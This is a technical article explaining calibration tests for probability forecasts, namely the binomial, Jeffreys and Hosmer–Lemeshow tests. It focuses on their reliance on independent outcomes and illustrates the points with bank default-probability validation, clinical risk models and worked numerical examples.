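# Calibration tests for probability forecasts: the binomial, Hosmer–Lemeshow and Spiegelhalter tests and their independence assumptions

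## What a calibration test asks and where independence enters

A probability forecast gives a number between 0 and 1 for an event that may or may not happen, such as a 30 percent chance of rain tomorrow or a 2 percent chance that a borrower stops paying within a year. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and a forecast together with its outcome makes one case. Forecasts are calibrated when they match the observed frequencies, so that the event happens in about 30 percent of the cases with a 30 percent forecast. A calibration test is a statistical procedure for deciding whether a gap between forecast and frequency is too large to be due to chance. The three standard tests are the binomial test, which checks a single forecast probability; the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which checks several groups of cases at once; and the Spiegelhalter test, which uses the individual forecasts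 without grouping them. The usual formulas for all three assume that the outcomes are independent, and most of the problems with the tests come from this assumption.

Checks of this sort go back to weather forecasting. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table from 1920 that groups 123 rain forecasts by their probability and counts how often it rained in each group. In the group from 40 to 49 percent, it rained 8 times out of 15. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test has been especially popular in medical statistics, according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025). It is still the baseline in *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers* (2026), a simulation study of logistic regression, which is a common way of estimating a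 probability from a person's characteristics.

Bank supervisors have a more pressing reason to test, because some banks are allowed to use their own models to work out how much capital they need. The main input is the probability of default (PD), the forecast probability that a borrower fails to pay within a year. Borrowers with the same PD form a rating grade. The rules of the Basel Committee (2022), the international body that sets standards for banking supervision, require these banks to compare the default rate in each grade with its PD and to update the analysis at least once a year. Supervisors can run the same comparison from outside the banks. Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues (2026) applied the binomial test to 2,250 yearly grade results from 45 banks in *Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data*, a staff paper of the European Banking Authority.

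### Calibration and discrimination

Let f be the forecast and Y the outcome. The forecasts are calibrated if P(Y = 1 | f = s) = s for every value s that the forecaster uses. This condition describes many cases, so a single case can hardly contradict it. For example, rain on only half of a long run of days with an 80 percent forecast of rain is strong evidence of miscalibration, but one dry day after such a forecast is not.

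Calibration is also only one part of forecast quality. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, imagine weather that alternates strictly between dry and wet days. A forecaster who announces 50 percent every day is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who correctly alternates between 0 and 100 percent. A third, who alternates between 10 and 90 percent, is not calibrated, because it never rains on the 10 percent days. Most people would still prefer the third forecaster to the first.

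The first forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Discrimination depends on how the forecasts rank the cases. If a bank halves all its PDs, the ranking of its borrowers stays the same, as does every measure of discrimination based on ranking, but the PDs are no longer calibrated. The Basel Committee's *Studies on the Validation of Internal Rating Systems* (2005) treat the two checks as "different tasks", and the European Central Bank's *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019) list them as separate areas of investigation. Gneiting and Resin's *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2022) splits a single measure of forecast quality, the forecaster's average penalty, into miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus a term for how uncertain the events were to begin with. The three calibration tests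 aim to detect miscalibration, though the Spiegelhalter test starts from a score that contains all three terms.

An invented set of 1,000 cases will serve to compare the tests. The forecaster used only three probabilities.

| Forecast | Cases | Events expected | Events observed | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 40 | 52 | 13% |
| 30% | 400 | 120 | 136 | 34% |
| 60% | 200 | 120 | 126 | 63% |
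| All | 1,000 | 280 | 314 | 31.4% |

The forecasts discriminate well, since the observed frequency rises steeply from group to group. They also look three or four percentage points too low in every group. A significance test assesses whether chance alone could plausibly explain that gap.

### How a significance test works

Tasche (2006), in *Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates*, gives the example of a bank that forecasts a 1 percent probability of default (PD) for a grade of 1,000 borrowers, so it expects 10 defaults. A year later, 19 borrowers have defaulted.

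The test starts from a null hypothesis, the claim being tested, which here is that the forecast of 1 percent is right. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as bad as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. If the defaults are independent, the probability of 19 or more is 0.7 percent, so either something rare has happened or the forecast was too low. Because the p-value is calculated by assuming that the forecast is right, it is not the probability that the forecast is right.

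The tester fixes a nominal level in advance, often 5 percent, and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is at or below it. In Tasche's grade this means rejecting at 16 or more defaults. With a true PD of 1 percent and independent borrowers, the probability of 16 or more defaults is 4.8 percent, while the probability of 15 or more is 8.2 percent. A test's size is the rate at which it rejects correct forecasts. Here the size is 4.8 percent, slightly below the nominal level only because the number of defaults must be whole. A test over-rejects if its size exceeds its nominal level.

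Power is the probability that the test rejects a wrong forecast, and it depends on how the forecast is wrong. If the true PD in this grade is 2 percent, double the forecast, the rule of 16 defaults rejects the forecast about 85 percent of the time. If the true PD is 1.5 percent, it does so only about 43 percent of the time. A bank that understates its risk by a third therefore has a better than even chance of passing, even with 1,000 borrowers in the grade, so passing is weak evidence that the forecast is correct. Rejecting a correct forecast is called a type I error, and accepting a wrong one is called a type II error. For a given set of data, making one rarer generally makes the other more common.

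Supervisors usually test only for PDs that are too low, because these leave a bank with too little capital. Casellina and colleagues therefore test the null hypothesis that a grade is "prudently calibrated" and reject it only when there are too many defaults. A doctor or a weather forecaster would normally care about errors in both directions.

### The shared null hypothesis and what it leaves open

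Apart from this matter of direction, the three tests have the same null hypothesis. For every case i,

pᵢ = P(Yᵢ = 1 | the stated information about case i).

In Tasche's formulation, the Spiegelhalter test concerns a claim that is conditional on the score the bank has given the borrower. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test examines the claim that the PDs of all the grades are the true ones, and the binomial test examines the same claim for one grade.

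The stated information matters because a probability is always conditional on something. Gneiting and Resin build this into their definitions by calling a forecast ideal relative to an information basis, meaning whatever the forecaster takes into account. A forecast that is ideal relative to at least one basis is calibrated. The forecaster who announces a 50 percent chance of rain every day is correct given only how often it rains, but badly wrong given yesterday's weather as well. These forecasts can still be calibrated, because calibration compares outcomes only with the forecasts themselves.

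Independence has not come up yet, and the null hypothesis does not contain it. It gives the probability of each event taken singly. That is enough to work out how many events to expect, and in the table above the answer is 280 whether or not the outcomes have anything to do with each other. But a test also needs to know how far the count is likely to stray from 280, and for this the single probabilities are not enough. The variance of the count, which measures its spread, is

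Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + 2 Σ cov(Yᵢ, Yⱼ),

where the second sum runs over all pairs of cases and cov, the covariance, is positive when two events tend to happen together. The usual formulas drop the second sum. For the 1,000 cases the first sum is 168, which gives a standard deviation of about 13, and an excess of 34 events then looks hard to explain by chance. There are 499,500 pairs in the second sum, however, so correlations too weak to notice between any two cases can add up to more than the first sum.

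A rejection is therefore evidence against the combination of two claims, that the forecasts are right and that the outcomes are independent, and the test cannot separate the two. Without assuming independence, Tasche recomputed the probability of 19 or more defaults in his example grade. He used a model where the economy affects all borrowers together, with a correlation of 5 percent between the hidden variables that trigger default. The probability rose from 0.7 percent to 11.1 percent, so a forecast that had looked clearly too optimistic became acceptable.

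### Independent given what?

Loans to two unconnected firms in different towns both depend on the economy, even though they seem independent. Suppose one year in four is bad for the economy, and every borrower has a PD of 0.5 percent in a good year and 2.5 percent in a bad one. Suppose also that borrowers default independently of one another within a year of either type. The outcomes are then independent given the state of the economy, which means that someone who knows the type of year learns nothing about one borrower from the other's default.

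For someone who does not know the type of year, each borrower's PD is the average over the years, ¾ × 0.5 + ¼ × 2.5 = 1 percent. News of one default makes a bad year more likely and so raises the probability of the other default. The probability that both loans default is 0.0175 percent, compared with 0.01 percent if the defaults were independent. The correlation between the two outcomes is about 0.8 percent, which is small but realistic, since the Basel Committee studies put typical default correlations between 0.5 and 3 percent.

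The two people are also making two kinds of forecast. A conditional forecast takes account of the current state of the world, so here it is 0.5 or 2.5 percent depending on the year. An unconditional forecast ignores the current state and gives the long-run average, 1 percent. Each is ideal relative to its own information. But 1,000 such borrowers would produce about 5 defaults in a good year and about 25 in a bad one, and hardly ever the 10 that the unconditional forecast suggests. A binomial test of the 1 percent forecast, with its cut-off at 16, would reject it in nearly every bad year, or about one year in four, although the forecast is exactly right as a long-run average. Adding borrowers would not help, because they all live through the same year. The Basel Committee studies describe checking such a PD as checking "the mean of a distribution", and one year supplies only a single draw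 from that distribution.

Tasche classes the binomial, Hosmer–Lemeshow and Spiegelhalter tests as conditional on the state of the economy. If the forecasts already include factors such as growth and unemployment, he argues, independence "may be adequate", because the forecasts may have captured most of what makes defaults move together. He rules out the assumption for unconditional forecasts.

His "may" matters because independence in the example holds given the type of year that actually occurs, which a forecaster in January seldom knows. Suppose she thinks a good year and a bad year are equally likely. Her forecast of 1.5 percent is correct given everything she knows, including all that anyone can see of the current state of the economy. The outcomes are still correlated, because all the borrowers will face the same good or bad year. Conditioning on current information reduces the correlation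 but removes it only if no common surprise remains, and recessions are often surprises.

Banks call conditional forecasts "point-in-time" and unconditional ones "through-the-cycle", but these labels are a poor guide to what a test may assume. Suppose each grade in a rating system has a constant PD and borrowers move to worse grades during a recession. Tasche calls this system through-the-cycle, while the Basel Committee studies call it point-in-time and note that people use the terms differently. A constant PD for a grade therefore doesn't show that the forecast ignores the economy, because that depends on the information used to assign borrowers to the grade.

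Independence over time is a separate assumption. Outcomes within one year may be correlated while the years are independent, and a tester with many years of data can use that. But default rates tend to persist from one year to the next, so Casellina and colleagues correct for this serial correlation as well as for the correlation within a year. When each forecast is made with the earlier outcomes already known, a weaker condition than independence is enough. Independence between forecast and outcome is a different property, and forecasts that had it would be worthless.

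Practice does not follow Tasche's classification very closely. The PDs that banks report to European supervisors are long-run averages, and Casellina and colleagues note that they are not meant to predict the default rate in a given year. These PDs are therefore unconditional forecasts, yet the staff paper first tests them with the ordinary binomial test, applied to each grade in each year at the 5 percent level. Casellina and colleagues acknowledge that independence of defaults is "rarely true in practice" and treat the resulting share of failures as an upper bound.

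## The binomial test of a single forecast probability

The binomial test applies when n cases share one forecast p, as the borrowers in a rating grade do. If the outcomes are independent, the probabilities of the single outcomes multiply. Any one pattern of k events and n − k non-events then has probability pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. There are C(n, k) = n!/(k!(n − k)!) patterns with k events, so the number of events D follows the binomial distribution:

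P(D = k) = C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

The p-value for an observed count d is the upper tail P(D ≥ d), the probability of d or more events. In the first row of the table of 1,000 invented cases, 400 cases had a forecast of 10 percent, and 52 events occurred instead of the expected 40. The p-value is 3.1 percent, so the test rejects the forecast at the 5 percent level but not at the 1 percent level.

The critical count is the smallest c for which P(D ≥ c) is at most the nominal level. For the first row it is 51, because the probability of 50 or more events is 6.0 percent and the probability of 51 or more is 4.4 percent. The size of the test is therefore 4.4 percent.

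The gap between size and nominal level can be much wider when events are rare. For a grade of 500 borrowers with a PD of 0.1 percent, the expected number of defaults is 0.5, the critical count is 3 and the size is only 1.4 percent. If the true PD is twice the forecast, the test rejects the forecast about 8 percent of the time.

### The normal approximation

For large n the binomial distribution is close to a normal curve with mean np and variance np(1 − p). The tester can then compute

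z = (D − np)/√(np(1 − p))

and look up the tail of the standard normal distribution. In the first row the mean is 40 and the standard deviation is √36 = 6, so z = 12/6 = 2.0, and the p-value is 2.3 percent.

The normal approximation gives a p-value below the exact 3.1 percent, partly because counts are whole numbers and the normal curve is smooth. A continuity correction, which starts the tail at 51.5 instead of 52, raises the p-value to 2.8 percent. Most of the remaining difference arises because the binomial distribution has a longer upper tail than the normal curve when the forecast probability is small. Without the correction, the approximate test rejects at 50 or more events, so its size is 6.0 percent, which is slightly too high.

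The error grows as events become rarer. For Tasche's grade of 1,000 borrowers with a PD of 1 percent and 19 defaults, z is 2.86 and the approximate p-value is 0.2 percent, while the exact value is 0.7 percent. Any computer can do the exact sum, so the formula is useful mainly for seeing how the result depends on n and for extending the test to cases with different forecasts.

Some versions of the test put the observed frequency in the denominator instead of the forecast. In the first row, this lowers z to 1.78 and raises the p-value to 3.7 percent. Tasche (2020) points out in *Proving prediction prudence* that the version with the forecast in the denominator rejects earlier whenever the observed frequency is above the forecast and no higher than one half.

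### One-sided and two-sided tests

The test so far is one-sided, with the null hypothesis that the true probability is no higher than p. This suits bank supervisors, who look for PDs that are too low. Döhler (2010), in *Validation of credit default probabilities via multiple testing procedures*, takes the perspective of the bank's own risk manager, who also uses PDs to price loans and wants to find errors in both directions.

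A two-sided test needs a rule for deciding which low counts are as extreme as the observed high one. One rule doubles the one-sided p-value, which gives 6.2 percent in the first row. Döhler notes that statisticians disagree about the definition and uses the rule built into the statistical software R, which adds up the probabilities of all counts no more probable than the observed one. Here those are the counts of 52 or more and 28 or fewer, and their probabilities total 5.5 percent. The normal approximation gives 4.6 percent, so at the 5 percent level it rejects a forecast that both exact versions accept.

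A one-sided test also gives the forecaster the benefit of the doubt. Tasche compares non-rejection to an acquittal for lack of evidence, and suggests also testing the opposite null hypothesis, that the true PD is at least as high as the forecast. Rejecting that hypothesis would count as proof that the forecast is prudent. In the grade of 1,000 borrowers with a PD of 1 percent, the exact test of the opposite hypothesis rejects at 4 defaults or fewer, and the usual test rejects at 16 or more. Neither test rejects if there are 5 to 15 defaults.

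### Pooling cases with different forecasts

The same idea works when the forecasts differ. The variance of the total count under independence, Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ), takes the place of np(1 − p), and the test statistic becomes

z = Σ(Yᵢ − pᵢ)/√(Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)).

The whole table has an excess of 34 events and a variance of 168, so z = 34/12.96 = 2.62 and the one-sided p-value is about 0.4 percent. The total does not follow a binomial distribution, but a computer can find its exact distribution by combining the three binomial ones, which gives an exact p-value of about 0.5 percent.

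The pooled result is much stronger than that of any single group. The z values for the 10, 30 and 60 percent groups are 2.0, 1.75 and 0.87. All three groups have more events than forecast, and pooling adds these excesses while the chance variation partly cancels. Pooling also cancels errors in opposite directions. If the 60 percent group had produced 92 events instead of 126, the total would be exactly 280 and the pooled z would be zero, although that group on its own would have a z of −4.0.

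Treating all 1,000 cases as if they had the average forecast of 28 percent leaves the expected count unchanged but overstates the variance, at 1,000 × 0.28 × 0.72 = 201.6, which lowers z to 2.39. The excess variance is Σ(pᵢ − p̄)², where p̄ is the average forecast, so it grows with the spread of the forecasts. Tasche warned in 2006 that averaging PDs within a grade can bias the variance in this way. For loans the effect is usually small because the PDs are small. If half the borrowers have a PD of 0.5 percent and half 3.5 percent, using the average overstates the variance by about 1 percent.

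### The Jeffreys test

Large banks in the euro area report the results of a Jeffreys test, a close relative of the binomial test, to their supervisor. The validation instructions that the European Central Bank (ECB) issued in February 2019 require one test for each rating grade and another for the whole portfolio. As in the binomial test, the null hypothesis is that the applied PD is not too low, and the model assumes independent observations.

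The Jeffreys test is Bayesian, so it describes uncertainty about the true PD with a probability distribution. It starts from a Beta(½, ½) distribution, a standard choice for a tester who does not want to favour any particular value between 0 and 1. After D defaults among n borrowers, Bayes' rule updates this to a Beta(D + ½, n − D + ½) distribution, whose mean is (D + ½)/(n + 1). The p-value is the probability, under this updated distribution, that the true PD is no higher than the applied PD. Unlike an ordinary p-value, it is the probability that the null hypothesis is true, provided one accepts the starting distribution.

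The exact binomial p-value can also be written with a Beta distribution, but with parameters D and n − D + 1. Tasche concludes from the similarity of the two formulas that the tests mostly give similar results, unless the number of defaults is very small or zero. For the 400 cases with a 10 percent forecast, the one-sided p-values near the cut-off are:

| Events | Exact binomial | Jeffreys | Normal approximation |
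|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0% | 5.1% | 4.8% |
| 51 | 4.4% | 3.7% | 3.3% |
| 52 | 3.1% | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| 53 | 2.2% | 1.8% | 1.5% |

The Jeffreys value is always lower than the exact one. It is close to the full probability of all higher counts plus half the probability of the observed count.

In small grades with low PDs, the difference can change the test result. Suppose one of 100 borrowers with a PD of 0.1 percent defaults. The exact p-value is 9.5 percent, while the Jeffreys value is 2.2 percent. A Jeffreys test at the 5 percent level therefore rejects whenever at least one borrower defaults. This happens 9.5 percent of the time when the PD is correct, so the test rejects correct PDs too often.

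The Jeffreys test can reject a PD even when nobody has defaulted. For five borrowers with a PD of 0.03 percent and no defaults, the exact p-value is 100 percent, but the Jeffreys value is 4.5 percent, which is a rejection at the 5 percent level. The starting distribution puts only about 1 percent probability on PDs that low, and five borrowers who repay are too few to raise that probability much.

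The ECB appears not to have replaced the 2019 instructions. Its *Instructions for supervised entities on how to complete the form* (2024) still require significant banks to submit validation results for their internal models on standardised templates. In the June 2026 release of its guide to internal models, the ECB (2026) expects banks to compare PDs with default rates every year and to set quantitative thresholds that trigger further investigation. Under the guide's validation chapter, statistical tests should be methodologically appropriate and cautious enough, but the chapter does not name a particular test.

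### Testing many groups separately

Even with independent outcomes, a tester who runs many tests should expect some false alarms. Döhler gives the example of a rating system with twenty grades, each tested at the 5 percent level. If every PD is right, the tester should expect one false rejection, and the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. With seven grades, the minimum that Tasche reports for the Basel rules, that probability is about 30 percent. These figures assume that each test has a size of exactly 5 percent, but exact binomial tests usually have a smaller size, so the true figures are somewhat lower. Among the 2,250 yearly grade results that Casellina and colleagues tested, up to about 112 false rejections could be expected.

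The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests to keep the probability of any false rejection at or below the nominal level. *T-Cal* (2022), a paper on calibration tests for predictive models, combines it with an exact binomial test for each distinct forecast value. In the invented table, the exact one-sided p-values are 3.1, 4.7 and 21 percent, so two of the three groups fail at the 5 percent level when tested alone. After the correction, the smallest p-value is 9.3 percent, so none fails. The pooled test still rejects the same forecasts at the 1 percent level because, unlike the correction, it takes into account that all three groups err in the same direction.

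Two refinements recover some of the lost power. Holm's procedure multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, K, the next smallest by K − 1 and so on, and stops at the first that is no longer significant. It rejects everything that Bonferroni rejects and sometimes more, with the same guarantee. The Min P method uses the fact that binomial p-values come in steps. Depending on the forecast, a group of 400 cases may be unable to produce a p-value of exactly 3.1 percent, and a very small group may be unable to produce any value between 0.5 and 9 percent. For each group, the method calculates the probability of a p-value at least as small as the smallest observed, and combines these into the probability that at least one group would produce such a value. In the table this gives 8.3 percent instead of 9.3 percent, and the gain is larger when many groups are small.

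Döhler applies these corrections to find out which grades are wrong. A joint test such as Hosmer–Lemeshow produces a single p-value for all the groups, so it avoids the problem of multiple tests but does not show which grades are wrong.

### Trivial errors in very large samples

No forecast is exactly right, and with enough cases the binomial test will reject almost any of them. Dividing the numerator and denominator of z by n shows why:

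z = √n (D/n − p)/√(p(1 − p)).

For a given gap between frequency and forecast, z grows with the square root of n. Suppose the forecast is 10 percent and the true probability is 10.1 percent, an error that would hardly matter to anyone using the forecast. With 400 cases, the test rejects this forecast barely more often than it would reject a correct one. With a million cases, it rejects the forecast about 95 percent of the time.

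The p-value therefore depends on both the size of the error and the amount of data, so a tester with a large sample should also look at the gap between the forecast and the observed frequency. If 101,000 events occur in a million cases, a 95 percent confidence interval for the true probability runs from 10.04 to 10.16 percent, so the forecast is almost certainly wrong, but only by a fraction of a percentage point. In the first row of the table, 52 events in 400 cases give an interval from about 9.7 to 16.3 percent, so the forecast might be right or might be six points too low. A tester can also build a tolerance into the null hypothesis, for example by testing whether the true probability exceeds 10.5 percent instead of 10 percent.

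Bank supervisors more often have too little data. The Basel Committee studies describe the scarcity of default data as a major obstacle to testing PDs, and attribute it to defaults being rare and correlated. Correlation also changes the critical counts.

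## The Hosmer–Lemeshow test across groups of forecasts

David Hosmer and Stanley Lemeshow published their test in 1980 as a check on logistic regression models. The usual check at the time, Pearson's chi-square test, compared observed and expected counts for every combination of the explanatory variables. Silva Filho and colleagues explain that this doesn't work well when there are many combinations. If a model includes age or weight, for example, almost every person has a unique combination, so most groups contain only one person and are too small for a useful comparison. Hosmer and Lemeshow instead sorted people by their forecast probability and divided them into groups, usually ten of equal size, called deciles of risk. The same calculation works for probability forecasts from any source. A bank, for example, can use its rating grades as the groups.

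### The statistic

Let group g contain n_g cases with an average forecast of p̄_g. The expected number of events is E_g = n_g p̄_g, and O_g is the number observed. The Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic is

H = Σ (O_g − E_g)² / (n_g p̄_g(1 − p̄_g)),

where the sum runs over the groups. Each term is the square of the z value from the binomial test of that group. Some textbooks and programs instead add (O − E)²/E for the events to the same expression for the non-events. The two versions are equal, because 1/p + 1/(1 − p) = 1/(p(1 − p)). For the 1,000 invented cases:

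| Forecast | Expected | Observed | Variance | Contribution to H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 52 | 36 | 4.00 |
| 30% | 120 | 136 | 84 | 3.05 |
| 60% | 120 | 126 | 48 | 0.75 |
| All | 280 | 314 | 168 | 7.80 |

H is 7.80, just below the 5 percent cut-off of 7.81 for three groups, so the test does not reject these forecasts (p-value 5.04 percent). One more event in the first group would raise H to 8.49 and lower the p-value to 3.7 percent. The pooled test rejected the same forecasts at the 1 percent level, but H squares the errors, which removes their direction. H would still be 7.80 if the 30 percent group had 16 events too few instead of 16 too many.

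### Why H follows a chi-square distribution

If the forecasts are right and the outcomes are independent, the count in a large group is approximately normal, with variance n_g p̄_g(1 − p̄_g), and its z value is approximately standard normal. By definition, the sum of k independent squared standard normal variables follows a chi-square distribution with k degrees of freedom, which has a mean of k and a variance of 2k. With three groups, H should therefore have a mean of about 3 and a standard deviation of about 2.4.

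The argument uses independence within groups to get the variance of each count. Positive correlation within a group raises this variance, which makes H too large on average. The argument uses independence between groups to add up the squared z values. Suppose the three z values have the right variance but are always equal, the most extreme dependence possible. H is then three times a single squared z. Its average is still 3, but it exceeds 7.81 about 11 percent of the time. A recession that hits every rating grade breaks both assumptions.

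Ebrahim, Khattab and El-Kotory (2026), in *A modified Hosmer–Lemeshow goodness-of-fit test for asymmetric links*, separate the contributions of single cases and pairs of cases to H. A group's excess of events is the sum of its cases' errors, Y − p. Squaring this sum gives the square of each error plus twice the product of the errors in each pair. In the 10 percent group, the squared excess is 144, of which 45.6 comes from single cases and 98.4 from pairs, so pairs account for 2.7 of the 4.0 that the group adds to H.

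These products average zero when the forecasts are correct and the outcomes are independent. They are positive on average if the group's forecast is wrong in either direction, but also if the forecast is right and the outcomes are correlated, so either problem can raise H. Ebrahim and colleagues show that the most powerful test for a weak correlation shared by all the cases in a group uses only the pair terms. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test is therefore almost a test for correlated outcomes, although people use it to look for wrong forecasts.

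### Degrees of freedom

For forecasts made in advance, the number of degrees of freedom equals the number of groups. Tasche uses this rule for probabilities of default (PDs). *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (Henzi, Puke and colleagues, 2023) gives the same rule for any data not used to estimate the model, and subtracts two for data that were used.

The reduction is needed because a fitted model has already adapted to the outcomes. A logistic regression with a constant term always makes the total number of expected events equal the total observed, so the group errors add up to zero. The fit also adjusts how steeply the forecast rises with the explanatory variables, which removes most of another degree of freedom. The figure of two is an approximation. According to *Improving the Hosmer-Lemeshow Goodness-of-Fit Test in Large Models with Replicated Trials* (2021), Hosmer and Lemeshow found that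 H follows a weighted sum of chi-square variables, then chose a single chi-square distribution because it was simpler and matched their simulations. In five simulated designs with ten groups, Ebrahim and colleagues found that the weights added up to between 7.57 and 8.00, close to the 8 that the rule assumes.

With ten groups, a tester who subtracts two degrees of freedom for forecasts made in advance will reject about 11 percent of correct forecasts at the 5 percent level, and one who forgets to subtract two for a fitted model will reject only about 2 percent of correct models. In the invented table, using one degree of freedom instead of three would lower the p-value from 5.0 percent to 0.5 percent.

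When the degrees of freedom are right and the outcomes are independent, the test rejects correct forecasts at close to the nominal rate. In simulations by Henzi and colleagues with samples of 1,024 to 8,192 cases, the test with ten groups rejected correct forecasts between 4.5 and 6.2 percent of the time.

### How the choice of groups changes the result

Most forecasts take more than three values, so the tester must decide how many groups to form and where to cut. Henzi and colleagues studied this choice with data on 30,000 credit card holders in Taiwan in 2005, of whom 22 percent defaulted. They fitted a logistic regression to 12,000 customers, used another 12,000 to correct its forecasts, and tested the forecasts on the remaining 6,000. They ran the test in 80 reasonable ways, combining five rules for cutting the groups with every number of groups from 5 to 20.

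Every grouping gave a p-value near zero for the uncorrected forecasts, but for the corrected forecasts the p-values ranged from 0.00 to 0.91. With groups of equal width, the p-value was 0.31 for six groups, 0.00 for seven and 0.38 for eight. With twelve groups of roughly equal size, it was 0.15 if forecasts exactly on a boundary went into the lower group and 0.91 if they went into the upper one. Few users would know which boundary rule their software uses.

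Part of this range is avoidable. The correction gave many customers identical forecasts, and two of the five rules sorted customers with the same forecast by whether they had defaulted. A group boundary that falls among these customers puts the defaulters on one side and everyone else on the other, which creates a misfit that the forecasts don't have. With one of these two rules, the test rejected the corrected forecasts for all 16 numbers of groups. With the three rules that ignored the outcomes, it rejected them in only 5 of 48 versions, all with groups of equal width. But even these three rules produced both the lowest and the highest p-values in the study.

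Ebrahim and colleagues found the same effect in a classic data set on 481 beetles exposed to eight doses of an insecticide. Beetles given the same dose have the same forecast. When the data listed the dead beetles first within each dose, H was 48.6 and the p-value was below one in ten million. When they put beetles with the same dose in random order, the p-value ranged from 0.006 to 0.78. With one group per dose, the p-value was 0.124. Keeping equal forecasts in the same group is therefore safer and makes the result reproducible.

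Another advantage of equal-sized groups, according to Ebrahim's 2026 thesis on tests for logistic regression, is that they avoid the empty groups that equal-width grouping can produce, which leave the tester with fewer groups than intended. In medicine, the groups sometimes follow treatment thresholds instead. Koziol (2020), in *A Note on Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models with Copas Statistics*, tested American equations for the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke on 6,520 people, using ten groups. An earlier study of the same equations had used four groups, divided at risks of 5, 7.5 and 10 percent. In Koziol's data, those limits would have put 47 percent of the people in the top group.

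The problem is smaller where the groups exist before the outcomes do, as with rating grades. In other cases, a tester can choose the groups in advance and publish the rule, so that someone who wants the forecasts to pass can't try several groupings and report the most favourable one. Henzi and colleagues also propose a replacement without fixed groups, based on a measure of evidence called an e-value.

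### Errors that cancel inside a group

Suppose 28 events had happened in the 10 percent group of the invented table and 132 in the 30 percent group. These groups would contribute 4.0 and 1.7 to H. Merged into one group of 800 cases, they would contribute nothing, because 160 events were expected and 160 happened. Wide groups can thus hide errors, and binning can never increase the calibration error, as *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves for a related test.

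Narrower groups average away fewer errors but make the remaining ones harder to detect. With k groups, the chance variation in H has a standard deviation of √(2k), so going from 10 groups to 40 doubles it. If the extra groups reveal no new errors, the misfit raises H by the same amount as before, which is now half as large relative to the standard deviation.

The Hosmer–Lemeshow test can miss some errors however narrow its groups are. *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers* (2026) includes a model of low birth weight, fitted to 188 births, that left out two interactions, one of them between smoking and the mother's weight. The test gave a p-value of 0.26 and so did not detect the omission. Two mothers with the same forecast could have different true risks, one above the forecast and one below. If such errors balance at every forecast value,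 the forecasts are still calibrated, so a test that groups cases only by forecast cannot detect them.

### Small expected counts

The chi-square distribution is only an approximation, and Tasche warns that it can be poor for small grades. In a grade of 100 borrowers with a PD of 0.1 percent, the expected number of defaults is 0.1, so a single default adds 0.9²/0.0999 = 8.1 to H. In a system with seven grades, the 5 percent cut-off is 14.1 and the other six grades contribute 6 on average. One default in the small grade therefore brings H to the cut-off in a typical year. If the other six grades follow the chi-square distribution exactly, the test rejects correct PDs about 7 percent of the time instead of the intended 5 percent.

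A common rule is to have at least five expected events and five expected non-events in every group. Ebrahim and colleagues consider one of each enough for their corrected version of the test, and suggest using fewer groups when a group has fewer than about 0.5 expected events. In their simulations based on data from burn patients, many of whom had risks near zero, the ordinary test rejected correct models 8 to 10 percent of the time.

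Simulation can also avoid the approximation. For forecasts made in advance, a computer draws a random outcome for each case using the forecast probability, calculates H, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of simulated H values at least as large as the observed H. Silva Filho and colleagues describe this procedure for calibration measures in general. It solves the problem of small counts but still assumes independence, because the computer draws each outcome separately.

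### Group averages and the variance

The denominator of H treats every case in a group as if it had the group's average forecast. As in the pooled binomial test, this overstates the variance by the sum of the squared differences between the forecasts and their average. If half of a group's forecasts are 5 percent and half are 35 percent, the formula overstates the variance by 16 percent, and the group's contribution to H is 14 percent too small.

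In 1999, Pigeon and Heyse proposed correcting this by using the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) as the variance. The correction makes little difference with ten groups sorted by forecast. Ebrahim and colleagues adjusted both tests to the same size and found that their power differed by 0.001 on average. Averaging the forecasts matters more in wide groups, such as the top group in the study with four risk categories. Pigeon and Heyse also subtracted one degree of freedom instead of two for a fitted model, which lowers the size to about 3 percent.

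### Adjusting for large samples

H grows in proportion to the number of cases if the gaps between forecasts and frequencies stay fixed. If the invented table had ten times as many cases and the same frequencies, H would be 78. In Koziol's study the risk equations predicted 869 cases of disease and 930 occurred, a gap of 0.9 percentage points in average risk. H was 42.3 and the p-value was below 0.00001. Koziol warns against confusing such statistical significance with practical importance.

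Paul, Pennell and Lemeshow suggested in 2013 that the number of groups should grow with the sample. For 1,000 to 25,000 cases, their rule uses about 2 + 8(n/1000)² groups, with a minimum of ten and a maximum of half the number of events or non-events, whichever is smaller. The formula gives 34 groups for 2,000 cases and 202 for 5,000. The additional groups increase the chance variation in H, which is meant to keep the power about the same as in a sample of 1,000.

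Ebrahim and colleagues found that this rule works badly in some settings. In a simulation where the forecasts separated likely from unlikely events very well, the test's size reached 11.7 percent at 20,000 cases. In another, where the model assumed the wrong shape of curve, the power fell from 45 percent at 2,000 cases to 6 percent at 20,000. They also fitted a model of hospital deaths to data on 8,873 seriously ill patients. The test's p-value was 0.000004 with ten groups, 0.02 with 355 groups of about 25 patients, and 0.78 with the 631 groups that the rule prescribes.

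Their remedy is to use groups of about 25 cases and a normal distribution with a corrected variance, which kept the test's size between 4.9 and 6.2 percent in their simulations. It does not show whether the misfit in the hospital model matters, because none of these p-values measures how wrong the forecasts are.

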